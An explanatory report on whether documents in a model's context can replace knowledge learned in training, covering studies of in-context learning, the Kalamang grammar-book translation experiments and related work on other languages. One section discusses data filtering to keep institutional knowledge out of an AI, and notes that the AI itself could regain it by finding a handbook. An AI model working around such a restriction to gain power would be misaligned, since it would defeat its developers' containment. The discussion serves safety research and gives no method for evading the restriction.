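# Learning from documents in context as a substitute for knowledge learned in training

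## What a model knows from training and what it reads in its context

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly scoring every possible next piece, picking one and adding it to the end. When the model answers a question correctly, the knowledge in the answer can come from its weights or its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that training sets and that stay fixed while people use it. Most of what a model can do comes from its weights, and above all from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The context is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including instructions, examples, documents and the question itself.

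A model can use knowledge it didn't learn in training if someone puts a document containing that knowledge into its context. In the best-known case, models translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a single grammar book. How far a document can replace training matters in practice to anyone who uses these systems, and one idea in AI safety depends almost entirely on the answer.

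Someone who wants a finished model to handle new material can fine-tune it, which means changing its parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or paste the material into its context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) contrasts slow and often expensive changes to a network's parameters with a fast computation that leaves them unchanged. The choice between the two is not obvious, so *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proposes a statistical test for making it.

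The amount of text a model can read at once is limited. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens. That was enough for 10 to 100 short worked examples but too small for a book. Inputs in CL-bench, a test of learning from documents by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), average about 10,400 tokens, or five times GPT-3's window, and the longest reach 65,000.

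### One fact, from document to answer

Take an invented port, Veldra, and a document of two sentences: "The landing fee at Veldra is 14 marks. Ships that arrive after sunset pay double." No model learned this in training, since the port does not exist. A user puts the document in the context and asks how much a ship pays to land there at noon. The model has so far written "The landing fee at Veldra is". The next word comes about roughly like this, on the standard description of the transformer (the design behind most language models) that Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, give:

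1. The program cuts everything (document, question, half-finished answer) into tokens and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. A table in the weights supplies the vectors.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At layer $l$ the vector at position $i$ becomes $h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$. The term $m$ comes from a block that works on each position separately. The terms $a$ come from attention heads, components that take a weighted sum of the vectors at this position and the ones before it. Attention is the only step that moves information from one place in the text to another, so this is where the document gets into the answer.
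3. One well-studied kind of attention head, the induction head, does just what this example needs. From the last token, "is", it finds the earlier "is" in the document, attends to the token right after it, "14", and copies information about that token to the end of the text.
4. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another table in the weights, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "14" comes out on top, the program writes it down and runs the whole thing again for the next word.

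A real model spreads this work over many heads, and the induction head is only the simplest part, but the basic account still applies. No weights change at any step, so the model can only guess if the user deletes the document.

The document supplied only one number here. The model's training supplied English, the idea that a fee is something one pays, the guess that a mark is a unit of money, and the ability to match a question to a statement phrased differently. A model without these would get nothing from the two sentences.

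### Three things that share a name

Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its context, with no change to its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that this definition was broad and that later work narrowed it to one architecture and one training objective. The broad definition covers at least three different abilities, which complicates the question of whether documents in context can substitute for knowledge learned in training.

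Examples in a prompt can help a model recognise a familiar task. Suppose a prompt shows some film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review. The model's pretraining data included plenty of film reviews, so the examples mostly indicate which of its existing skills the user wants.

**Looking up a stated fact.** The landing fee at Veldra is 14 marks because the document states it.

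Some questions require a model to learn a new rule from a document and apply it to an unseen case. For example, the model may have to work out that a ship reaching Veldra after sunset pays 28 marks. The number 28 does not appear in the document, so the model cannot copy it and has to combine the rule and the fee that the document gives.

For a manual to replace training, the model has to rely mainly on learning rules from it, because no manual lists every case the model will meet. Results on familiar tasks and simple look-up are therefore weaker evidence of whether a manual can replace training than they seem.

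Brown and colleagues said they did not know whether GPT-3 was recognising tasks it had met in training or learning new skills from scratch, and they described these as two ends of a spectrum. They placed the use of made-up words near the learning end. Given a definition of the invented verb "screeg", GPT-3 wrote a plausible sentence with the past tense "screeghed". They placed translation at the other end because they thought a model must learn it in pretraining. The Kalamang experiments later gave some reason to doubt that view.

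*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) led many people to doubt that models learn from examples in their context. Min and colleagues took 12 models and 26 datasets, gave the models 16 labelled examples by default, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. A model learning the task from the examples should have done much worse. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the format did affect scores. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels in the examples, these models do not learn new tasks at the time of use. They added that giving examples in context might not work at all on a task if the model had not already learned that link.

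That probably doesn't hold in general, though it would be very good news for anyone hoping to keep a subject out of a model's reach if it did. The average hid some large exceptions, including a difference of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial phrases, and Min and colleagues themselves cite later work in which reversed labels hurt performance much more than random ones. The test also used tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase, which these models could easily have learned in pretraining. If a model ignores instruction in a task it can already do, that is weak evidence about how it would treat instruction in a task it can't.

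In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared how well models did when the examples in a prompt had correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed with every prompt. "0" might stand for a positive review in one prompt and a negative one in the next, so a model could learn its meaning only from the examples. Across 16 datasets and three model families, scores with random labels stayed flat as model size and the number of examples increased, while scores with arbitrary symbols rose. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model called OPT did as well with symbols as with ordinary correct labels. Pan and colleagues called the ability measured with random labels task recognition and the one measured with symbols task learning. They suggested that earlier work had missed task learning because it mostly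 used smaller models and few examples.

Still, little in that experiment is new to the model. A model that learns to write "0" for a positive review already knows what a positive review is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be mapping new patterns onto concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning a more advanced form of task recognition.

Later work has sharpened the distinction between recognising a task and learning its rule. On the whole, it has strengthened the evidence for rule learning but also made that ability look more fragile. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that models of 3 to 34 billion parameters use partly separate machinery for the two abilities. Induction heads were mostly associated with recognition: the top 10% of them ranked at around the top 20% of heads for recognising the task, but only around the top 50% for learning it. Wang, Tang and colleagues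 had already reported, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies rules given in its context or copies the examples there. Each prompt defines four word endings, for instance *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It shows three of the four combinations on invented words, including "big one" as *zud-or-um*, and asks for "big many" on the new word *wug*. A model that applies the definitions would answer *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the nearest example would answer *wug-or-um*. Both methods appear to use the context, and an ordinary test would not always tell them apart.

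Of 17 models, six put at least 70% of their weight on the copied answer (counting only that answer and the one that follows the rule), eight put 30% or less on it, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split, since a 12-billion-parameter model copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter model applied the rule. One model with many saved stages of training could copy endings and reproduce combinations from the prompt early on. It needed about 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining to pick the right unseen combination at better than chance, and about 3.6 trillion to write it unaided. These are open models, and none is a 2026 flagship, so the one-third that copied is not an estimate for the best current systems. The order in which the abilities appeared matters more, because it suggests that models acquire the ability to learn a rule from context through training, and only late in the process.

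Theoretical work suggests something similar. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) considers a learner that has trained on a fixed list of tasks and then meets one that is not on the list. The best policy for the training objective is to treat every context as one of the listed tasks, which is pure recognition. But in a small regression problem, as training data grew, the learner first approximated a solution that also works on new tasks, and only later memorised the list. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a trade-off, determined by the training data, between picking the right known task and coping with unseen ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the new task must not be totally unrelated to those seen in training.

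In realistic documents too, a system can look up the right page and still fail to learn the local rules that define a complete answer. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, tried twelve methods of retrieval, reflection and checking on CL-bench and got limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt. Of the requirements a good answer had to meet, 76.7% were missing from the user's question, though 95.5% could be traced to the document. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test for models that also process images, grades grounding in the context, application of new information and learning of new knowledge as separate levels.

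### Withholding knowledge, and handing it back

The difference between knowledge from training and knowledge from context matters for a safety proposal called data filtering, in which developers remove texts on a subject before training. They could use it to build a domain-restricted system, an AI deliberately trained on some subjects and not on others. Suppose they removed institutional knowledge, meaning how firms, markets, governments, laws and payment systems work and how to act through them. The AI would be less able to open an account, hire a contractor, register a company or work out which official has to sign a document. It might be excellent at chemistry or code and still have few ways of using that skill to gain power, whatever its goals.

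A manual in a model's context might supply knowledge that was withheld in training. Texts about institutions are easy to find, and many of them, such as staff handbooks, statutes and a bank's help pages, exist to help newcomers. If a restricted model with a handbook in its context performs like a model that learned the subject in training, the restriction lasts only until someone, or the model itself, finds the handbook. But people who write handbooks assume that their readers already know what a contract or a debt is. A model that lacks all of that knowledge may be like the reader who has the two sentences about Veldra but doesn't know what a fee is. We can't tell by argument alone which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

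### A yardstick for substitution

The usual experiment compares closed-book with open-book performance: the same test without the relevant document in the context, and with it. Brown and colleagues took over these terms from research on question answering, and their own figures show how much the comparison depends on the subject. On one set of trivia questions GPT-3, closed-book, scored 71.2%, ahead of the 68.0% of a system that could search 21 million documents. On questions about finer details in Wikipedia GPT-3 managed 29.9% and the searching system 44.5%. (The searching system had also had fine-tuning, so this isn't a clean contrast between weights and context.)

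A gain from closed-book to open-book shows that a document helped. It does not show how much training the document replaced. For that one also needs to know how well a model does after learning the subject the ordinary way. The following measure is this report's own, and none of the works cited here uses it:

$$\text{substitution} = \frac{\text{restricted model with document} - \text{restricted model without}}{\text{fully trained model without document} - \text{restricted model without}}$$

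In an invented example, a restricted model scores 30 on a test of commercial procedure without a manual and 55 with one, while a fully trained model scores 70 without the manual. The manual adds 25 points and full training adds 40, so the gain from the manual is 62.5% of the gain from full training.

A figure of 0% means the document didhelp not at all, and 100% means it closed the whole gap. The figure can exceed 100%, and easily will on look-up questions, because a model answers better from a page that states the answer than from a vague memory of it. The figure is meaningless when the two closed-book scores are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also applies only to one test and one document, and closing 62.5% of the gap in points doesn't mean the document supplied 62.5% of the missing knowledge.

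Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt often lead a model to recall memorised training text. If the "restricted" model did encounter the subject in training, a document may only prompt it to recall what it already learned, and the measure would count that recall in its numerator as substitution.

Most experiments lack one of the three scores, and which one is missing depends on where the material came from. With invented material, the missing score is that of a fully trained model. Dou and colleagues report that a model solved under 1% of CL-bench tasks without the documents, and that the best of ten models solved 23.7% with them. Much of the content is fiction written for the test, so no model learned it in training, and the gain from the documents can't be compared with the gain from training. A language with almost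 no written record raises the same difficulty. With real statutes and handbooks, many models have probably learned about tax and employment law in training, but nobody has a matching model that hasn't. Getting all three scores requires pretraining two models that differ only in the withheld subject, then testing the restricted one with and without the documents. Data filtering experiments come closest to this, but there are few of them because pretraining is the expensive part of building a model.

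## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. The language has virtually no text on the web (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024, *An Incomplete Loop*), but the linguist Eline Visser published a dictionary of it in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. Kalamang is therefore close to ideal for comparing closed-book and open-book scores, because a model without the grammar should score near the minimum.

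Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, used this material to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model translates between English and Kalamang using the grammar, a bilingual word list and about 400 parallel examples, which are sentences paired with their translations. The test has 100 sentences, 50 for each direction. Tanzer's team also prepared shorter versions of the book. *Cartridges* (2025), which compresses the book into a trained memory, describes two of them. One is about 50,000 tokens long and contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list. The other is about 100,000 tokens long and contains the chapters the team thought most important.

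### One sentence and its gloss

Visser wrote the grammar for linguists, and it follows their conventions. A paragraph states a rule, and examples follow with a gloss, a line that gives the meaning or function of each part of each word. Here is one of her examples, with the technical labels put into plain English:

| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | na | ma | se | nan=i | koyet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
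| Gloss | dog | already | fish + object ending | consume | he/she/it | already | consume + linking ending | finish |

Visser translates this as "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." A careful reader can see that the object comes before the verb and takes the ending *-at*, and that there is no word for "the". The reader can also see that *koyet*, "finish", comes after a verb where English would put "after" in front.

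One test sentence is *Desili koyet an koi panggutki tenaunat tawara*, and its reference translation is "After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel." Someone who has studied the dog and the fish will recognise *koyet* and can guess from the ending of *tenaunat* that it is the thing being chopped. But they can't translate the sentence without learning that *desili* has to do with planing and *tenaun* is a keel. The same few grammatical patterns recur in many sentences, but nearly every sentence needs new words.

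### The scores and the claim for Gemini 1.5

The benchmark uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a translation's character sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. Let $P$ be the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Then

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

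with $\beta = 2$ as the usual setting, which gives recall more weight than precision. Suppose the reference is *sorat* and a model writes *sor*, leaving off the object ending. Counting only pairs of characters, both of the model's pairs (*so*, *or*) are in the reference, so $P = 1$, but the reference has four pairs, so $R = 0.5$. The score is about 56. A measure that only counted whole words would give zero. The full version averages over sequences of one to six characters, and a variant called chrF++ also counts words and word pairs, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

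Neither score measures meaning. For example, the reference translation for one short test sentence is "He has a kidney-disease." The translation "He is sick" conveys most of that meaning but shares few letters with the reference.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer's team reached 45.8 chrF translating from English into Kalamang, and that a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Google then released Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose million-token context window could hold the whole grammar, and reported a score of 59.1, slightly above the linguist's. Most people who say that a model learned a language from a book are referring to this result.

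The comparison with the linguist is weak evidence. The 2.1-point gap could easily be luck, since the standard deviation was around 3 points when Shaw and colleagues resampled their own Kalamang results. The linguist also didn't speak Kalamang and, according to Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, may have learned from the test sentences while working through them. For the Gemini report, the same person rated the model's translations alongside their own.

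The test sentences are also easy. To find out what a good score would be, Aycock and colleagues put them into Dutch, German, French and Spanish with Google Translate and had a Gemini model translate them with no reference material. They found that any score under 50 chrF++ is far below the model's scores in those languages. So the claim to examine is that a book takes a model from almost no ability in Kalamang to basic competence, which is still remarkable.

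### Splitting the book in two

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated the parallel examples and the word and phrase pairs (about 18,000 tokens) from the explanations (about 81,000). They combined the two halves of the test so that they could use all 100 sentences in both translation directions, and scored the translations with chrF++. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the Pro model. Flash is now old, so these figures are best read as a record of how a model performed at the time.

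| In the context | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples picked to match each word | 900 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Removing four-fifths of the book made no difference to translation into English but lowered the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues recovered most of that loss by giving the model the same examples in a tidier format with their glosses, which scored 33.7. In the last row, the program looked up five of the book's examples that contained something similar to each word in the sentence, and showed the model only those. This used under 1% of the tokens in the whole book and scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book into Kalamang.

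The sentence about the keel illustrates the scores. With no document, Gemini produced "The young man is very strong." With the explanations, it produced "Desi is already here and she is asking for a drink", treating the word for planing as a name. With the examples, it produced "After planing, I again cut the keel", and with the whole book, "After I planed, I went to cut the keel." Both are nearly right, and both correctly reflect *koyet* and the object ending.

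Aycock and colleagues concluded that almost all the improvement comes from the parallel examples, and found no evidence that models use grammatical explanations effectively for translation. The explanations alone still doubled the score into Kalamang and more than doubled it into English, so it is wrong to summarize the result as "the grammar is useless", as people sometimes do. The examples alone achieved 85% of the whole book's gain over no document into Kalamang and 101% into English, while the explanations alone achieved 50% and 68%. These percentages add up to well over 100% because the two parts overlap. The finding is that the explanations add little for a model that already has the examples.

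### Words and rules

One reason for the overlap is that the explanations contain many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues reprint one passage as an example of pure explanation, but it includes the meanings of *leng* ("village") and *lenget* ("villager"). A model could learn both words from the passage without using any of its rules.

They tested how well vocabulary explains the scores. For each kind of prompt, they counted what share of the distinct words in the reference translations appeared somewhere in the context. The whole book covered 45.7% of these words for translation into Kalamang, the examples 41.4% and the explanations 35.0%. They fitted a straight line across 17 kinds of prompt to predict the score from this coverage alone. Coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English. They took this to mean that the explanations help only by bringing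 in more words.

The line is worth a closer look. Their published figures for Kalamang give roughly

$$\text{chrF++} \approx 14.4 + 0.37 \times \text{coverage in per cent}$$

The whole book covers 4.3 points more vocabulary than the examples do, for which this line predicts a gain of 1.6 chrF++ points. The actual difference was 3.6. Individual prompts typically miss the line by about 4 points, so the other 2 points may well be noise, but a real effect of that size would be undetectable here. Three of the 17 prompts contained no Kalamang, so they had zero coverage and very low scores, and including them makes the line fit much better. Without them, coverage accounts for about 57% of the variation, which is still a strong relationship but leaves room for other factors.

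In the same table, the word list covers more of the needed Kalamang words than the book's examples do (54.3% against 41.4%) but scores slightly lower, so the model must be getting something from whole sentences that it can't get from a list of words. Glosses, which are very short grammatical explanations attached to the words they explain, also helped with translation into Kalamang. The book's sentence pairs scored 26.6 without glosses and 33.7 with them, although by Aycock's count the glossed version covered less vocabulary. Glosses didn't help with translation into English, where the two versions scored 33.1 and 32.8.

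The whole book may also help a little more than its example sentences alone. When Aycock and colleagues added the word list to both, translation into Kalamang scored 38.3 with the whole book and 34.7 with the plain sentence pairs, even though the book again covered less of the vocabulary. The book also has glosses, which the plain pairs lack, so the explanations may not account for the difference. Still, the Kalamang results are better described as a lack of evidence that explanations help than as evidence that they don't, and it is hard to support the stronger claim with only 100 short sentences.

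The model, then, mostly used the book to look up words and reuse the patterns around them. It got comparatively little from statements of rules. This is less impressive than learning a grammar, but it would be enough for many practical purposes, as a good phrasebook often is.

Some models also benefit more from explanations than others. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, scored 2.7 translating into Kalamang with no document and 3.3 with the 81,000 tokens of explanations, a gain of only 0.6 points. Gemini gained 11.6 points from the explanations alone. The examples raised Llama's score to 9.7.

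### A small translation model trained on the same sentences

If the useful part of the book is about 1,200 sentence pairs, a large model with a long context window may be larger than necessary for using them. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, on those pairs in about an hour on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the whole book in its context, but only 28.6 into English, against Gemini's 34.4. Adding the benchmark's 400 separate training sentences raised the small model's scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

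Fine-tuning worked very well for NLLB, a specialised model that already translates between some 200 languages, so Kalamang was a familiar kind of task. It did far less for the large models. Gemini fine-tuned on the same pairs scored 20.2 into Kalamang and 19.3 into English, well below the 26.6 and 33.1 it scored with those pairs in its context. Aycock and colleagues suspect that Gemini's earlier training to follow instructions interfered.

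All this makes the Kalamang result less unusual. A conventional method given the same sentences translates about as well in one direction. The large model's advantage is that it needs no further training.

### Nepali and Guarani

The Kalamang result could be a fluke, and the test had only 100 sentences, while standard translation tests usually have 500 to 1,000 or more. So Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Paraguayan Guarani, using a grammar of each language and an established test of 1,012 sentences. Gemini's training data includes both languages, though probably not very much of either.

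| In the context | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Examples only | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Explanations only | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |

For Nepali, the book made almost no difference. For Guarani, it made translation worse. The explanations alone lowered the model's scores by about 7 points in each direction, while the examples had roughly no effect. Aycock and colleagues read this as support for their view of Kalamang, and the results do fit that view, because the examples do better than the explanations wherever the two differ by much.

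It also suggests that a reference document helps most when the model knows nothing of the subject. A model that already has some competence can do worse after reading tens of thousands of tokens about it. The cause isn't clear. The long prompt may draw attention away from the sentence to be translated, or the style of a descriptive grammar may make the output less like ordinary prose. A smaller part of the trouble with Llama was that it often didn't put its translation on the first line, where the scoring program looked for it. Measurements of how much a document can replace training will therefore tend to understate the effect when the model already partly knows the subject.

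### Tasks that are about grammar

Perhaps translation is simply the wrong use for a grammar. Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks that depend on it more directly.

In the first test, Gemini saw a real Kalamang sentence and a damaged copy, and had to pick the real one. The copy had two adjacent words swapped, two random words swapped, or all its words shuffled. Guessing would score 50%, and Gemini scores 99% or 100% on the same test in English. In Kalamang, every prompt did poorly on adjacent swaps, scoring only about 7 percentage points higher than with no document. On shuffled sentences, prompts with the book's examples scored up to 18 points higher than prompts with its explanations, which is surprising because the explanations specifically cover word order.

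The second task was to gloss a Kalamang sentence, given an English translation and the sentence's word parts. Linguists do this when they document a language. Gemini labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations.

Grammatical information did help when it came from Grambank, a database covering thousands of languages. For each language, linguists have answered standard questions, such as whether it has definite articles (Kalamang doesn't). Aycock and colleagues turned the entries for Kalamang and English into a prompt and added it to the book's examples. This combination did best on both tasks. It beat the examples alone by up to 3 points and the whole book by up to 8 at picking out real sentences, and it reached 46.1% in glossing.

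These gains over the examples are small. In glossing, the difference is 0.7 points on a test of 97 sentences, which must amount to a handful of word parts. The prompt with the list of features was also long, at about 68,000 tokens, because each entry included a definition of the feature and instructions for the linguists who code it. So length alone can't be the problem with the book's explanations. The database's answers are direct and always in the same format, which may make them easier for a model to use than an author's prose, but nobody has tested this separately.

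Liu and colleagues tried a sketch of Kalamang grammar about a dozen lines long, with rules such as subject before verb, object before verb, no articles, and negation at the end of the clause. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 2 models, always with example sentences chosen to match the words in the source sentence. In one condition they added the sketch and the closest dictionary entries, but most of the models struggled to use them. For example, "The rope is wrapped around it" is *Karek mat kokarap* in Kalamang. Given the examples, the sketch and the dictionary entries, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote *Karek mambon guanggarien ma he me*, in which only *karek*, the word for rope, is correct.

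The same models could follow a stated rule when the task involved only one. Liu and colleagues also tested them on simple functions such as $y = 5x + 3$. GPT-4 Turbo got 30% of the outputs right from examples alone and 96% when given the function. A dozen lines of correct grammar are not enough for translating a sentence, which requires applying several rules at once to unfamiliar words and choosing among forms that no single rule determines.

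They also asked the models to state the grammar after seeing example sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo got five of 18 features right and GPT-4 Turbo got four, with "unsure" counted as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo said that the object follows the verb, when in Kalamang it comes before. The models may still be able to put words in the right order, because Liu and colleagues found on their simpler tasks that stating a rule and applying it are largely unrelated abilities in these models.

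### Later models and a harder language

Newer models do better on Kalamang, and in the few results that exist the book's role looks much the same. Shaw and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also has a window of about a million tokens. These are its scores, which seem to be for translation into Kalamang:

| In the context of GPT-4.1 | chrF | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Grammar | 44.7 | 40.5 |
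| Parallel sentences | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Both | 58.2 | 55.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash never scored above 44 chrF++ in this direction, even with the book, the word list and the extra sentences together, so GPT-4.1 gets much more from similar material. But adding the grammar to the parallel sentences raised GPT-4.1's chrF by only 1.5 points, half the standard deviation. The 12-point gap between the grammar and the parallel sentences is harder to interpret. In later tests, "grammar" meant the entire book, including its examples. If it meant the same here, the gap shows the value of extra sentences and is little evidence about the value of explanations.

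In April 2025, Meta's *Llama 4* page reported Kalamang scores to demonstrate the models' handling of long contexts. The larger model, Maverick, scores 54.0 chrF into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Into English it scores 46.4 and 46.7. The smaller Scout also does slightly worse into Kalamang with the full book, at 39.7 against 42.2. If anything, then, adding the second half of the book made translation into Kalamang worse. Meta ran these tests internally, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, advises the usual caution about developers' own figures. Meta gives no score without the book, so these results don't show how much the book helped.

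The more useful part of Shaw's study concerns Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people around Lake Chad with very little digital text. Shaw and colleagues scanned a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitised, extracted 2,001 example sentences, and had native speakers translate 2,000 new English sentences for a test. The test sentences, such as a warning to put on gloves and safety glasses before using a grass cutter, are much closer to what people write than those in the Kalamang test.

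On the general half of this test, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 chrF with no document, 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and just the example sentences. On the other half, about health and humanitarian aid, it scored 16.0, 23.4 and 24.3. Shaw and colleagues had expected the grammar to be more useful on this half, since its examples cover little medicine and a model would have to generalise, but it was not.

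A linguist who knew no Kanuri also translated 102 of the general sentences, using the dictionary and the full grammar. He scored 19.3, level with GPT-4.1 with the examples. Native speakers then translated the translations back into English so that a reader could judge whether the meaning had been preserved. On a scale where 100% means as good as a native speaker's translation, the linguist got 27%, the model with the examples 29% and the model with the grammar 21%, all with wide margins of error.

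One linguist and 102 sentences aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a descriptive grammar is a poor source for translation, whoever uses it. If a trained linguist could translate well from the same grammar, the models would be at fault in the Kalamang experiments, and better models would presumably fix the problem. Visser's book, like the Kanuri one, describes a language for people who study languages. A document written to teach a task might work better for both people and models, perhaps partly because it would contain more worked examples.

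The same model, given the same kinds of material, scores 58 on Kalamang but only around 20 on Kanuri, where the sentences are longer and more realistic. Part of the drop comes from the metric, which gives no credit for near misses. In one case the English word "toad" came back as "frog" from the model's translation and as "salamander" from a native speaker's. But people also often judged the translations to be bad, and even on simple sentences from a Kanuri language handbook, GPT-4.1 reached only 32.6 chrF at best.

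Researchers still use the Kalamang test. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the 50,000-token version of the book and about 375 sentence pairs, but doesn't print any of the material, to avoid leaking it into future training data. That risk is growing, because the test sentences have been online since 2020. Low scores without a document suggest that the 2024 models hadn't learned them, but each new model also needs to be tested without one.

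Nobody seems to have repeated Aycock's split of the book on a flagship model from 2026. Such a model might well get more from the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, since Flash got much more from them than Llama 3.1 8B did. Researchers have also begun using reinforcement learning to reward models for making good use of a grammar.

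## Training models to use the grammar of a language they have not seen

The models in the Kalamang experiments were not specifically trained to translate from a grammar. If using a reference document is a skill, practising it on some languages should improve a model's translation of others, and results from models without this practice understate how far a document can replace training on the language itself.

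In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the models to translate eleven languages and dialects with reference material in the prompt, then tested them on others.

### The prompts and the languages

Each prompt contains one sentence to translate and a short introduction to the language and where people speak it. It also includes two dictionary entries for each word, three or five parallel examples and, where a grammar is available, two passages from it. A program picks the entries, examples and passages that share the longest sequence of text with the source sentence. The prompt ends with an instruction to reason about the language step by step before giving a final translation.

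The training set had about 23,600 sentence pairs. More than half were translations into German from four varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. The rest were translations to and from English for seven other varieties: Choguita Rarámuri, Gyeli, Japhug, Kagayanen, Tuatschin, Ulwa and Vamale. Their sentences came from published grammars. These seven had no adequate dictionaries, so a language model wrote the entries, and nobody who speaks the languages checked them.

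Šnajdr's team held out two further varieties of Romansh and five other languages: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The main test has 100 English sentences to translate into each of these five languages.

### Learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct translation and raises the probability of each token in it. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for translations it has produced itself. The version here, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

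1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and final translation.
2. A program computes the chrF of each final translation against the reference and divides it by 100. An answer with no readable final translation gets zero. The reasoning gets no score of its own.
3. The program compares each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards in its group. If $\mu$ is the group's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$. Suppose two answers score 0.20, four score 0.30 and two score 0.40. Then $\mu$ is 0.30, $\sigma$ is about 0.07, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0 and +1.4.
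4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable, including their reasoning, and the tokens of below-average answers less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from the original model keep the changes small.

The reward does not depend on whether the model used the dictionary. But if the model has not learned Ulwa, the answers that score above its own average will mostly be ones that take words and patterns from the prompt, so training should reinforce using the prompt this way.

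### Results on held-out languages

The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.27 equals 27 on the usual chrF scale. The last column shows the scores from the same test on the five unseen languages with the documents removed.

| Training | Romansh, in training | Romansh, held out | Kalamang | Five unseen languages | Same five, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
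| Supervised | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Llama showed the same pattern on the five unseen languages, with 0.14 before training, 0.09 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.24 after reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on Romansh because the model could store Romansh in its weights. Every training sentence gave it the exact German words to produce, so it could learn what Romansh words mean and rely less on the dictionary. Without documents, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.46 on the varieties it had trained on, while the reinforcement-trained model fell from 0.52 to 0.30. Knowing Romansh helps with a closely related variety but not with Dinka. Reinforcement learning gave the model much less information about any particular word and mainly reinforced a way of working from the prompt,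 which is useful for any language that comes with a dictionary.

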